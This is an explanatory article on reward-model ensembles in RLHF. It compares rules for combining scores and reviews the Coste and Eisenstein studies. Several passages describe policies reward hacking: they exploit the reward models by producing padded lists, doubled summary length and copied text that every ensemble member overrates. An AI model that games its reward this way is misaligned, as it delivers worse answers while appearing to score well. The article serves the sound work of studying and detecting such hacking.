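One reward model can score two responses 5 and 3 while another scores them 0 and −2, and both fit the comparisons equally well. Taking the lower of the two models' scores for each response would then always use the second model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a training term that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

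Developers usually combine an ensemble's scores in one of three ways: they take the average, take the minimum, or subtract λ times the variance from the average, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies each rule to three responses from five reward models, with λ = 0.5 (the scores are invented):

| Response | True quality | Members' scores | Average | Minimum | Average with penalty |
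|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Padded list | 0.3 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

One member overrates the off-topic answer so badly that the average ranks it above the careful answer. The minimum and the penalty both prevent this. But all five members overrate the padded list, so it wins under every rule. Increasing λ doesn't help, because the members disagree no more about the list than about the careful answer.

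Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −β log(average of exp(−score / β))

The formula approaches the average of the members' scores when β is very large, and the minimum when β is close to zero. Truncating the formula's expansion after the variance term gives the variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2β). With β = 1, the off-topic answer scores 0.72, below the careful answer's 1.00. If every member scores a response exactly 2, the formula returns 2 for any β.

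### What ensembles of reward models reduced

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences. The five models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initialization of the last layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people.

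In one test, the policy generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward score was kept. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the quality of the chosen response by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, averaging the ensemble's scores did not prevent reward hacking, and the quality of the chosen response eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores avoided this.

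When the researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning, no rule prevented reward hacking alone. The minimum and penalty rules did so only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, that second penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. These are good results, but the judge was also a neural network. If it too overrated padded lists, they would have counted as an improvement.

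Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people and asked how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Some ensembles combined five models from the same pretrained network, and others combined models from all five.

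All 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons. They disagreed much more when ranking new responses, especially when the models came from different pretrained networks. Given 16 responses, two such models ranked different ones first more than half the time.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers had the policy write several summaries and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model rated this summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the scoring, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. Separate pretraining thus more than doubled the ensemble's gain over a single model, from 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points. The larger model had trained on the same comparisons and might share some of the smaller models' errors, but a separate language model used as a judge also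 rated the ensembles higher. On conversations with an assistant, that judge found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

In these tests, the average usually did as well as any other rule and the minimum did worse, unlike in Coste and colleagues' noisy experiment. One likely reason is that Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 responses, while Coste and colleagues searched through 12,500. A larger search is much more likely to find a response that a single member badly overrates.

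### Flaws that every member rewarded

Separate pretraining still left some errors in place. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning and found five changes that every member of a separately pretrained ensemble rewarded:

| Task | Effect on the policy's responses |
|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | About half became lists, compared with 8% in the training data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
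| Reddit summaries | The longest stretch of text shared with the original post doubled |
| Factual summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
| Factual summaries | Fewer contained numbers |

The summary lengths suggest how this happens. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so every reward model could learn that longer is better. The training data contained hardly any summaries as long as those the policy later wrote, so the models had little chance to learn when a summary is too long. Like the shortcut shared by the five cat-dog classifiers, this preference comes from the shared training data, so changing the random seed doesn't remove it.

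Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources ensembles need or explained their limits. *RewardUQ* (2026) still describes them as the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. One design that needs fewer resources gives a single network several final layers, and another adds a small set of trainable weights to the same network for each member. The second protects better against reward hacking, according to research cited in *UMM-RM* (2025). *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports in its title that pretraining is a source of bias. In both designs, all members share one pretrained network, so they would all inherit its biases.

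*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that evaluators with different seeds, or even different models, won't necessarily make different errors once a policy optimizes against them. It cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their errors, probably because all the reward models came from the same language model.

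A team can look for flaws that reward models share by tracking simple properties of the responses, such as length or the percentage that are lists, and comparing them with the training data. A jump from 8% to 50% lists is easy to see even when the reward models all agree on high scores. This only catches changes in properties that someone thought to measure, so people also need to read a sample of the highest-scoring responses.
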